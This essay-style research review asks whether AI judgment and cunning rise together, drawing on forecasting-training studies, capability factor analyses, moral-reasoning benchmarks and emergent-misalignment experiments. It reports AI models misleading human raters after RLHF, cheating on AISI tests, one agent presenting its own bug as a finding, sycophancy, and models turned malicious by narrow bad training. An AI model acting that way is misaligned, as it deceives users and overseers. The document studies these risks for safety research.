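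In the toy example, the same procedure would leave a correlation of about zero. But a real model that is unusually good at coding for its date also tends to be unusually good at science, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain why real scores rise together.

This still doesn't show that we live in the deep world, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in size and cost. A rich developer can buy better training for both forecasting and scheming, even if they are separate skills. If differences in developers' budgets shifted both scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the noise were the same as before, the correlation after removing the trend would be 4.7² / (4.7² + 9) ≈ 0.71, which is what Krakauer found. Nineteen models are also too few to correct for size, budget and company at once.

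Psychologists have had a similar argument for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation, which Krakauer applies to AI. Each test might draw on many small abilities, and scores would correlate because the tests share some of them. If there are 100 unrelated small abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random 50, then two tests will have about 25 in common. Their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

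Thomson's explanation falls between Burnham's two worlds and seems the most plausible of the three for an AI adviser. Predicting how enemy generals will react probably takes much the same knowledge of people as predicting how a cabinet rival will. Knowing how often past truces collapsed is much less useful against the rival. If so, improving the adviser's knowledge of people would make it more cunning, while improving its knowledge of truces would mostly improve its judgment.

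### Safety tests that track capability

Some researchers have compared AI models' general capability with their performance on tests that come closer to measuring judgment and conduct. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether tests presented as measures of AI safety measure anything other than capability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

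Researchers gave 26 chat models twelve capability tests and used the first principal component of the results, which captured 71% of the variation, to give each model a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results of each safety test, after reversing some tests so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They wrote correlations as percentages and counted anything below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

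| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% with capability |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% with capability |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% with capability |
| Brier score | Gives more accurate probabilities | 95.5% with accuracy |
| Calibration error | States confidence that better matches results | 20.1% with accuracy |

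The last two rows compare the models' probabilities with their accuracy on a test of general knowledge, not with the capability score.

More capable models had more moral knowledge, just as they had more of other kinds of knowledge. But they behaved worse in the games and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Both of those tests measure how models tend to behave, which depends a great deal on post-training, so these results don't show that skill at manipulation rose with capability.

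Ren and colleagues also tested knowledge that could help someone make weapons. On biology, the correlation was −87.5%, which is negative because a model is scored as safer when it knows less. As the models became more capable in general, they gained this knowledge as well as knowledge of ethics. That is roughly the pattern you would expect for judgment and cunning in the deep world, but you would also expect it if the pretraining text simply contained both the ethics and the biology.

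The two measures of forecasting quality gave very different results because the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a term for how uncertain the outcomes remain once you have heard the forecast. Suppose one adviser is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is 95% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across models that differ widely in knowledge, the Brier score therefore mostly measures knowledge.

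Calibration by itself barely correlated with accuracy, and it was worse in chat models than in models that had only been pretrained. This is some of the better evidence that part of good judgment doesn't come with general progress. A minister needs that part, because an adviser that knows a great deal but can't tell when it is guessing is dangerous to rely on. Noisy measurement can also produce a low correlation, although Ren and colleagues found a similar result for image classifiers.

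All these figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and developers have changed post-training a great deal since. Burnham and Krakauer cover newer models, but they analysed capability tests and did not recalculate the correlations for ethics, sycophancy or calibration. Researchers since then have mostly studied how many dimensions capability itself has.

### How many dimensions there are

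Krakauer found signs that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after that, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from only four models, so it could easily be due to chance.

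Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five tests and correlated what remained. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. If you subtract each model's average from its five scores, what remains must add up to zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), so these may be real groups of skills beyond the general factor.

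In September 2026, an extension of Epoch's index gave each model four ability scores instead of one and let each test depend on them in different proportions. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than using one. But only about 6% of the possible model-test pairs had scores, and repeated runs produced different abilities until the modellers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a family usually improves on the last. The number of abilities is therefore partly the modellers' choice, and none of the four corresponds to judgment or to skill at manipulation.

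The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed their own method of evaluating AI, think this approach is unreliable for AI. They point out that earlier analyses found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on which models and tests they included. An ability can show up as a factor only if the models differ in it. If every model in a generation were equally good at manipulation, or if no test measured it, the analysis would miss it. They criticise Burnham in particular for using mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

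Their alternative defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. Comparing these ratings with a model's successes and failures gives a profile of the model, which can predict how it will do on tasks it hasn't seen. Given one question a model would answer correctly and one it would get wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly between 73% and 85% of the time across 15 models, where guessing would give 50%. This method is better for comparing judgment with cunning, because someone could rate how far forecasting a truce and planning a leak demand the same abilities. The choice of 18 abilities is also an assumption, but it is stated openly, so people can dispute it.

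### Judgment at work

A single index can also hide large differences between a model's abilities in practical work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that involve judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

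A month later, Hong (2026) covered newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the important findings. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness when they asked models to invent a new training technique. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had got from their own technique.

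The 17-point gap may be another effect of Claudiness, since much of this work is agentic. It comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation, so it is weak evidence about judgment in general. But a minister would recognise the models' mistakes. An adviser that mistakes a flaw in its own method for a discovery about the enemy has poor judgment, however well it does on science questions. If this kind of judgment lags behind test scores, people who want it early can't just wait for general progress.

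### A test that includes cunning

The five tests in Krakauer's main analysis cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The tests with the largest weights in Burnham's general factor are similar, with some puzzles and games added. Some of the agentic tests require planning, but none of these tests measures whether a model can manipulate a person or give someone good advice on beating a rival. So the general factor is evidence that mathematics and coding rise together, but it provides very little evidence about whether judgment and cunning do. In the experiments on political persuasion, persuasiveness rose only slightly with computing power, which gives some reason to doubt that cunning rises automatically with other abilities.

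Burnham suggests testing the deep-world hypothesis by checking whether an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for still follows the general factor. Manipulation might be a good candidate, because few developers would set out to teach it. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, and rewarding answers that users like may teach some manipulation by accident.

A proper study would give the same models three sets of tests. To test judgment, it could ask them to forecast events that happened after their training ended, scoring accuracy and calibration separately, and to trace the consequences of policies whose results are known. To test cunning, it could ask them to persuade people of randomly assigned claims, some true and some false, and to advise a player in a negotiation game such as Diplomacy. The advice would be scored by whether the player wins, not by judges' ratings,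 because a persuasive model could get high ratings for bad advice. The third set would be ordinary tests of general capability.

The models should have been released within a few months of each other, so that improvement over time can't produce the correlation. Developers would also have to supply the versions with the fewest safeguards, as signatories of the European code already promise to do for their testers.

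The researchers could then calculate how strongly judgment and cunning correlate among models of equal general capability. If r_JC is the correlation between judgment and cunning, and r_JG and r_CG are their correlations with general capability, this partial correlation is

(r_JC − r_JG · r_CG) / √((1 − r_JG²)(1 − r_CG²))

Suppose judgment and cunning each correlate with general capability at 0.8. If they correlate with each other at 0.64, their partial correlation after controlling for general capability is zero, so general capability accounts for their whole connection. It would still leave 36% of the variation in judgment unexplained, and a developer could try to improve that part without expecting cunning to increase. If judgment and cunning instead correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.44, and even the part of judgment that general capability doesn't explain tends to come with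 cunning.

The study would need about 40 models to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.44 from zero. That many would be hard to find within a few months, especially since versions of the same model hardly count as separate cases, and testing persuasion on people is expensive. Even with enough models, a developer's budget could raise judgment and cunning together in ways the capability tests miss. The most direct evidence would therefore come from training a model on one ability and measuring the effect on the other.

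## Training forecasting and self-assessment by themselves

In 2025 and 2026, several groups did half of that experiment: they trained language models to forecast and measured how much the forecasts improved. Their work is the best guide so far to whether developers can advance judgment ahead of other skills by training it directly.

### Turning old news into practice questions

A language model's training text doesn't cover events that happened after the text ends, so developers can use those events to train the model to forecast. They turn a later news article into a question, show the model only articles from before the event, and reward its forecast according to what happened. Because the outcome is already known, they don't have to wait, for example, ninety days to find out whether a truce held.

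In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues automated nearly all of this work. They began with about 248,000 articles from five news outlets. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Another removed questions that the article didn't clearly answer and rewrote any that gave the answer away. About 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions remained.

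More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answers. When the researchers trained a model without removing these leaked answers, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints instead of weighing evidence.

Earlier projects mostly used yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A model can get half of those right with bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning. The model is much less likely to guess correctly by luck when the answer is a name.

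Chandak and colleagues had the model give its best answer and a probability q that the answer was right. They scored it like this:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If an answer has probability c of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected score is 2cq − q². This is highest when q = c, so the model does best by reporting its real confidence. But the expected score is then only c², which is small for hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with zero confidence on about 40% of questions.

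The researchers therefore added one point for every right answer. The 10% guess then earns 0.11 on average. The best q is still 10%, because the bonus doesn't depend on q. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. When it was rewarded only for right answers, the model became so overconfident that it would have scored better by never claiming any confidence.

During training, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm strengthens the reasoning behind the attempts that score above average. Many developers also divide the scores by how much they vary among the attempts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ALPHABET* that this step can harm calibration. The variation depends on how the event turned out, so dividing by it gives some outcomes too much weight. In their experiments, the forecasts became too extreme, but the model still picked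 the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### How much the forecasts improve

Chandak and colleagues used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, then tested it on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. The questions came from outlets not used in training. The model got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times its size. It also picked the right answer more often than the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, though a little less often than some other large models.

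The model's calibration also improved on other subjects, including short factual questions and graduate-level science, so it seems to have learned something general about how sure to be. Ren and colleagues found that more accurate models were barely better at this part of judgment.

The forecasting skill was less general. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, so the researchers added 2,000 of those to the training set. Since practice on one kind of forecast doesn't always improve another, we shouldn't assume that it also improves scheming.

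Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a larger model on only 5,120 yes-or-no questions. They rewarded it with the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. This rule heavily penalizes false certainty: 80% confidence in something that doesn't happen earns −1.6, and 99% confidence earns −4.6. They then tested the model on 293 Metaculus questions about later events. Lower is better in both columns.

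| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the original model was almost useless on these questions. Using a model seven times larger improved the score by 0.036, while training the smaller one improved it by 0.068. Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own platform for generating such training data, so they have an interest in the result. But they published the model and the data, so other researchers can repeat the test.

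In both experiments, the model read articles that had already been chosen for it. Ye and colleagues trained a model called AlphaBet to find its own evidence. Given an event and a date, it searches and reads news published up to that date, runs calculations if needed, and estimates probabilities. It repeats this for later dates as more news becomes available. The researchers used 1,028 events from a prediction market, with about four dates for each.

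On 230 events from March to May 2026, training raised the model's accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores are higher than those in the table because they add up the errors for every possible outcome.

Ye and colleagues then worked out where the improvement came from. They collected the articles that AlphaBet had found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set. The articles found after training improved the scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. But when the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. AlphaBet had therefore improved mostly at judging evidence and only slightly at finding it.

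This is encouraging for anyone who wants good judgment without skill at planning and manipulation, because judging evidence is less like planning than a many-step search is. However, practice at searching does seem to matter. When Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model with Chandak's method, it searched less, using 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score got slightly worse on these events, perhaps by chance, but improved on another test. A developer who wants the best forecaster therefore has some reason to train an agent, as Branwen predicted.

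### Forecasting and general progress

Models also become better forecasters without any special training. Ye and colleagues ran several general-purpose models through the same search process. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.719, Kimi K2.5 0.663, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.656 (lower is better). With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved to 0.624, about the same as AlphaBet.

AlphaBet's starting model came out in July 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Very roughly, then, forecasting training gave a model the forecasting ability that a leading developer's general model had about half a year later. The two models differ in much more than release date, and a developer could also give the newer one forecasting training. Still, a lead of several months is about what differential development needs, if the same training doesn't improve cunning just as much.

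Finnveden warns in an essay for Forethought that such leads may not last. Larger models could make specialised methods obsolete, and companies will spend heavily on anything that makes their AI generally more useful. He therefore favours methods that improve as computing power grows, such as having AI systems write and resolve huge numbers of forecasting questions. Chandak and colleagues have since built such a system.

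The software around a model also affects how well it forecasts. *FutureEval spring results*, a report on a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, found that using GPT-5.4 was the strongest predictor of a good score, although the effect was not statistically significant. But the best entry that prompted a model only once came 18th of 173, whereas a similar entry had come second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. Entrants are gaining more from software that searches for evidence and combines several forecasts.

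### Whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison between them and AI. Half its questions come from data series, such as stock prices, and half from prediction platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of a question about whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

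In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster*, a report on one AI system, claimed that the system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the test used questions whose outcomes were already known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had matched them on the live benchmark. The best was from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time. Questions from prediction platforms depend more on judging unusual events, and on these it ranked above the superforecasters.

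Critics object that the human forecasts are old. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different ones since, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* added that the superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure and without teams, which usually improve their results. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

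Some systems may also be copying market prices. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench can show forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objected that nobody had checked whether the top systems were copying market prices too.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who only copied the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, both lower than copying would have scored.

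ForecastBench has also tested so many entries that a few could beat the market by luck. Dominus compared 527 of them with the market prices they had seen, and 442 did significantly worse. After Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, no entry did significantly better, including the superforecasters. Dominus also tested Cassi's system and the superforecasters separately, because other people had singled them out before this analysis. In those tests, both beat the market.

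These objections cast more doubt on how well AI forecasts by itself than on whether it has caught up with people. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to add a little information to the market price. But a minister considering a secret truce offer has no market price to start from. Professional forecasters also still beat the bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, which is another reason for caution.

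### Knowing when one is guessing

An adviser with good judgment should also know when not to trust its own forecast. This is part of what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2024) argues that AI has become smarter without becoming equally wise, and that metacognition is the main thing missing. One of its examples is a leading heart specialist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

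They think "perspectival metacognition" has received less attention than other kinds of metacognition. Interest in metacognition in general has grown enormously along with language models, and calibration is fairly easy to test. Perspectival metacognition includes recognising the limits of one's own point of view, seeking out other people's, and balancing interests that have no common measure. The minister would need it to weigh the returning prisoners against the people left under occupation. Forecasting questions can't train this directly, because no later event shows whether the balance was right.

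Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a model to state both its answer and its strategy for reaching it, and rewarding the model only if both are right. They do not test this. The method requires someone to decide which strategy was right, and Johnson and colleagues point out that a human judge may like an answer for the wrong reasons.

They hope that wiser AI would also be more cooperative, since people who are good at this kind of thinking tend to care more about the common good. But they also give as an example of wisdom a political consultant who imagines how a candidate might lose to make sure the candidate wins. Perspective-taking can help the minister understand both the people in the occupied district and the rival in the cabinet. Calibration alone is useful to a schemer, who can prepare a fallback for the steps of a plot most likely to fail.

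Some of this self-knowledge already exists inside models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer would turn out to be right. The first model they used had 8 billion parameters and was already trained in forecasting. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The average calibration error was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

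The gap was even larger in two general-purpose models, where the probes reduced calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 in one and from 0.255 to 0.102 in the other without changing the models. A developer may be able to improve an AI adviser's self-assessment by extracting information already in it. That seems less likely to make the adviser cunning than teaching it something new would, although the person reading the probe would still be better informed.

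The same experiments give a reason to distrust the explanations that come with forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from what the model had read. This moved its forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of those its written reasoning did not detectably change. When they made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and full reasoning made it right only 1.9 percentage points more often. A minister who checked every step of such reasoning might be checking steps that had little effect on the forecast.

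The model was also easy to fool. When the researchers added one misleading article, the model accepted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of questions. An enemy who wanted the minister to accept the truce might only have to plant a story saying it was exhausted. Training on ordinary news, where most reports are true, does little to teach a model to doubt what it reads.

### Which skills get feedback

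Reinforcement learning improves whatever a developer can score, so a lot depends on which kinds of judgment and cunning produce clear results. Finnveden hopes developers can speed up understanding of the world without also speeding up technology, because he sees four differences between the two. Technology provides better feedback and is easier to describe with precise mathematical models. It also divides more easily into specialised parts, whereas understanding often requires messy information from many fields. Finally, technology is usually less political, so people trying to understand the world have to work harder to correct for bias. He allows exceptions to all four, but thinks they hold often enough that different methods will help with understanding than with technology.

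Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, is much less hopeful. He has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. He thinks this is partly because AI training needs either enormous amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and these fields offer neither. His view is compatible with Finnveden's account of what a deliberate effort could achieve, because Dai is describing what happens if nobody makes that effort.

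Training on old news gives models quick feedback on forecasts of events a few weeks or months away, although forecasting once seemed to be another field with slow feedback. For events more than a year away, Finnveden expects too few known outcomes to train on, so developers will have to rely on people's opinions of the reasoning. He suggests training a model only on text several years or even decades old, so that it could practise long-range forecasts on history it hasn't seen. It would be hard to keep every trace of later events out of that text.

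Some of the skills involved in cunning are also easier to score than others. A developer can find out within minutes whether a chatbot has changed someone's mind, but would have to wait years to see whether a plan to take over a political party had worked. Training on whatever is easiest to score therefore helps short-range forecasting and persuasion, but does little for moral reasoning or long-range scheming. A company that trains this way could end up with an adviser that is good at predicting next month's news and sounding convincing, but poor at judging whether its advice is wise.

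*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people approved of the models' answers more often, although the models were no better at the tasks. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

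Those models are old, but political persuasion experiments published in December 2025 found a milder version of the same problem when replies were selected for their predicted effect on the listener. Scoring forecasts against events avoids this, because no argument can make a broken truce count as one that held. That protection depends on keeping forecasts away from anyone who might act on them and change the outcome. Using old news guarantees that forecasts can't affect the outcome, because the events are already over.

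### The missing measurement

None of the three forecasting experiments included planning or persuasion among its main tests. But Chandak and colleagues hope that much more training of this kind will make models better at seeking information and updating their picture of the world, two long-standing challenges, they say, on the way to general intelligence. If they are right, some of that improvement would probably help with planning too.

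Chandak's and Turtel's groups have published their trained models, and the original Qwen3 models are also public, so researchers could give both versions the tests of persuasion and negotiation that a comparison across many models would also need. They would have to run the tests with and without a planning loop, because better forecasts alone should improve the loop's choices. Testing a third copy, given the same amount of training in something unrelated such as mathematics, would show whether forecasting practice in particular had caused any change.

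The subject of the practice questions may matter as much as the method. Researchers could train one model to forecast harvests and epidemics and another to forecast what particular politicians will do, then compare how well they advise someone who wants to beat a rival. If only the second model got better at giving such advice, developers could reduce the danger by avoiding questions about particular people. The resulting model would be more useful to a health ministry than to a minister at war, whose decision about the truce depends on predicting what the enemy's leaders will do.

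## Moral knowledge and moral conduct

A developer who can't avoid teaching an AI adviser to predict people can still try to influence how it uses that ability. On this approach, good judgment and cunning would differ mainly in the character of whoever has them, an idea Aristotle developed in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to reach whatever target you set yourself. It is admirable if the target is noble and "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what should be done in a particular situation, requires cleverness, but it also requires aiming at the right target, which only good character ensures.

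On this view, wisdom requires the same skill that cunning people use. Aristotle allows that a clever bad man deliberates "correctly" in one sense, because his plan works, though what he gets is a great evil. He also thinks good instincts are dangerous without wisdom, and compares them to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly. An AI adviser that favoured peace but could not foresee the enemy rearming during a truce might fail in this way.

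In modern terms, cleverness is a capability and character is a set of propensities. If Aristotle is right, developers can't train full practical wisdom without also training many of the skills that scheming requires, so they have to rely on shaping character. His argument doesn't cover every part of good judgment, though. An adviser can give a calibrated estimate of whether a truce will hold without having any particular character or finding the best way to reach a goal.

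### Recognising what is right and doing it

Aristotle also thought bad people could not be wise, because wickedness distorts their view of which goals are worth pursuing. If the same were true of AI models, developers could check a model's character by asking it moral questions. But in Ren and colleagues' tests, the more capable models knew more about morality and yet behaved worse.

These results fit Aristotle's distinction between understanding, which is only the ability to judge what should be done, and practical wisdom, which directs action. A model can be good at judging what someone ought to do even if that judgment has little effect on what the model itself does.

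A manipulator also gains from knowing what people find fair. Suppose a wavering member of parliament will support the truce only if her district gets at least 40% of the money for rebuilding. Any adviser planning an offer needs to know what she would consider an insult. An honest adviser might then suggest 50%, because the district suffered half the damage, while a cunning one might suggest 40% and a speech praising the government's generosity.

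Moral knowledge may help less with arguing, since appeals to listeners' moral values did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But a schemer can use that knowledge to decide what to offer, what to hide and whom to blame.

Some bad conduct may come from poor moral judgment. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat on its tests, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks some may have genuinely misunderstood. In those cases, a model that better understood how a rule applied to its situation might also behave better.

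### How well models reason about right and wrong

Many tests of moral reasoning check only whether a model reaches an acceptable verdict. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) examined how models reach their verdicts. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write scoring guides for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in all. A criterion might require the model to identify someone the decision affects, or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. A separate language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

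The researchers focused on the reasoning that models write before they answer. On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those for weighing considerations logically. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning left out the risk that students who relied too much on the tutor would think less independently and soon do worse in tournaments, which is the kind of consequence a minister would want an adviser to notice.

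Scores on MoReBench had almost no correlation with scores for mathematics, coding, general reasoning or popularity with users (−0.245 to 0.216). This suggests that moral reasoning, like calibration, does not simply improve along with other abilities. But the comparison covered only 14 models, and if the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of that size would still show about 0.2 or less roughly one time in seven. The smallest model in a family also often got the highest score, perhaps because larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The test may therefore partly measure how much a model writes.

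Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the original test was unfair because the philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had only been asked for an analysis. Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to write the same kind of list for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered. The table gives the results for four of the models, with scores weighted by the importance of each criterion.

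| Model | Score for its own guide | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human-written scoring guides did not meet MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general enough to fit different good answers. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The original results therefore made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are.

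But the last row of the table makes the other results less impressive. If a model with 3 billion parameters can list most of what the philosophers listed, this part of the test is easy. Zhu and Lazar accept that a list mainly shows what a model knows, and that organising the considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the small Llama model by 8 points on lists and by 16.5 points on answers.

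The minister needs help weighing the interests of the prisoners against those of the people in the occupied district, since anyone can see that both matter. A manipulator may need little more than the list of what matters, which a model that runs on a laptop can provide. Models' weighing can also be unstable, and an enemy could exploit this by putting irrelevant emotional details in a letter. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which such details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

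### How bad conduct spreads

Even small models often have moral knowledge, so an important question is whether developers can train a model's conduct without changing its skills. The first evidence comes from experiments that made models behave worse.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training in bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

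In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples for each subject, then tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Given a prompt for ten quick ways to get money, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned.

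Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples to copy. Its conduct still worsened in general, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which models learn to represent many characters, good and bad. Training a model on bad car advice strengthens its representation of the sort of character who would give that advice. Such a character also does other bad things, so the model begins to behave badly in areas unrelated to cars.

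To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that did most to produce misaligned answers. The most powerful one was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

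In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. Strengthening a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models returned those models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the swindlers' memoirs in an adviser's pretraining text can affect its character as well as its knowledge.

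These changes in conduct seem to leave much of a model's knowledge intact. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal actions, but not to make more factual errors. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Coherence is a low standard, and neither result measures planning or persuasion, but they suggest that a model's character can become much worse while it keeps most of its ability.

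Dishonesty may be hard to confine. A developer who trains an adviser to mislead the minister's cabinet rival might get one that misleads the minister as well. Aristotle thought that anyone with practical wisdom would have all the virtues, and emergent misalignment looks a little like the same pattern among vices. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's conduct worsened much more on some questions than on others, and that its internal activity before the bad training could partly predict which ones.

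Training on good behaviour in one area can also improve behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the number of insecure examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviour did not disappear completely.

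### Character as a direction inside a model

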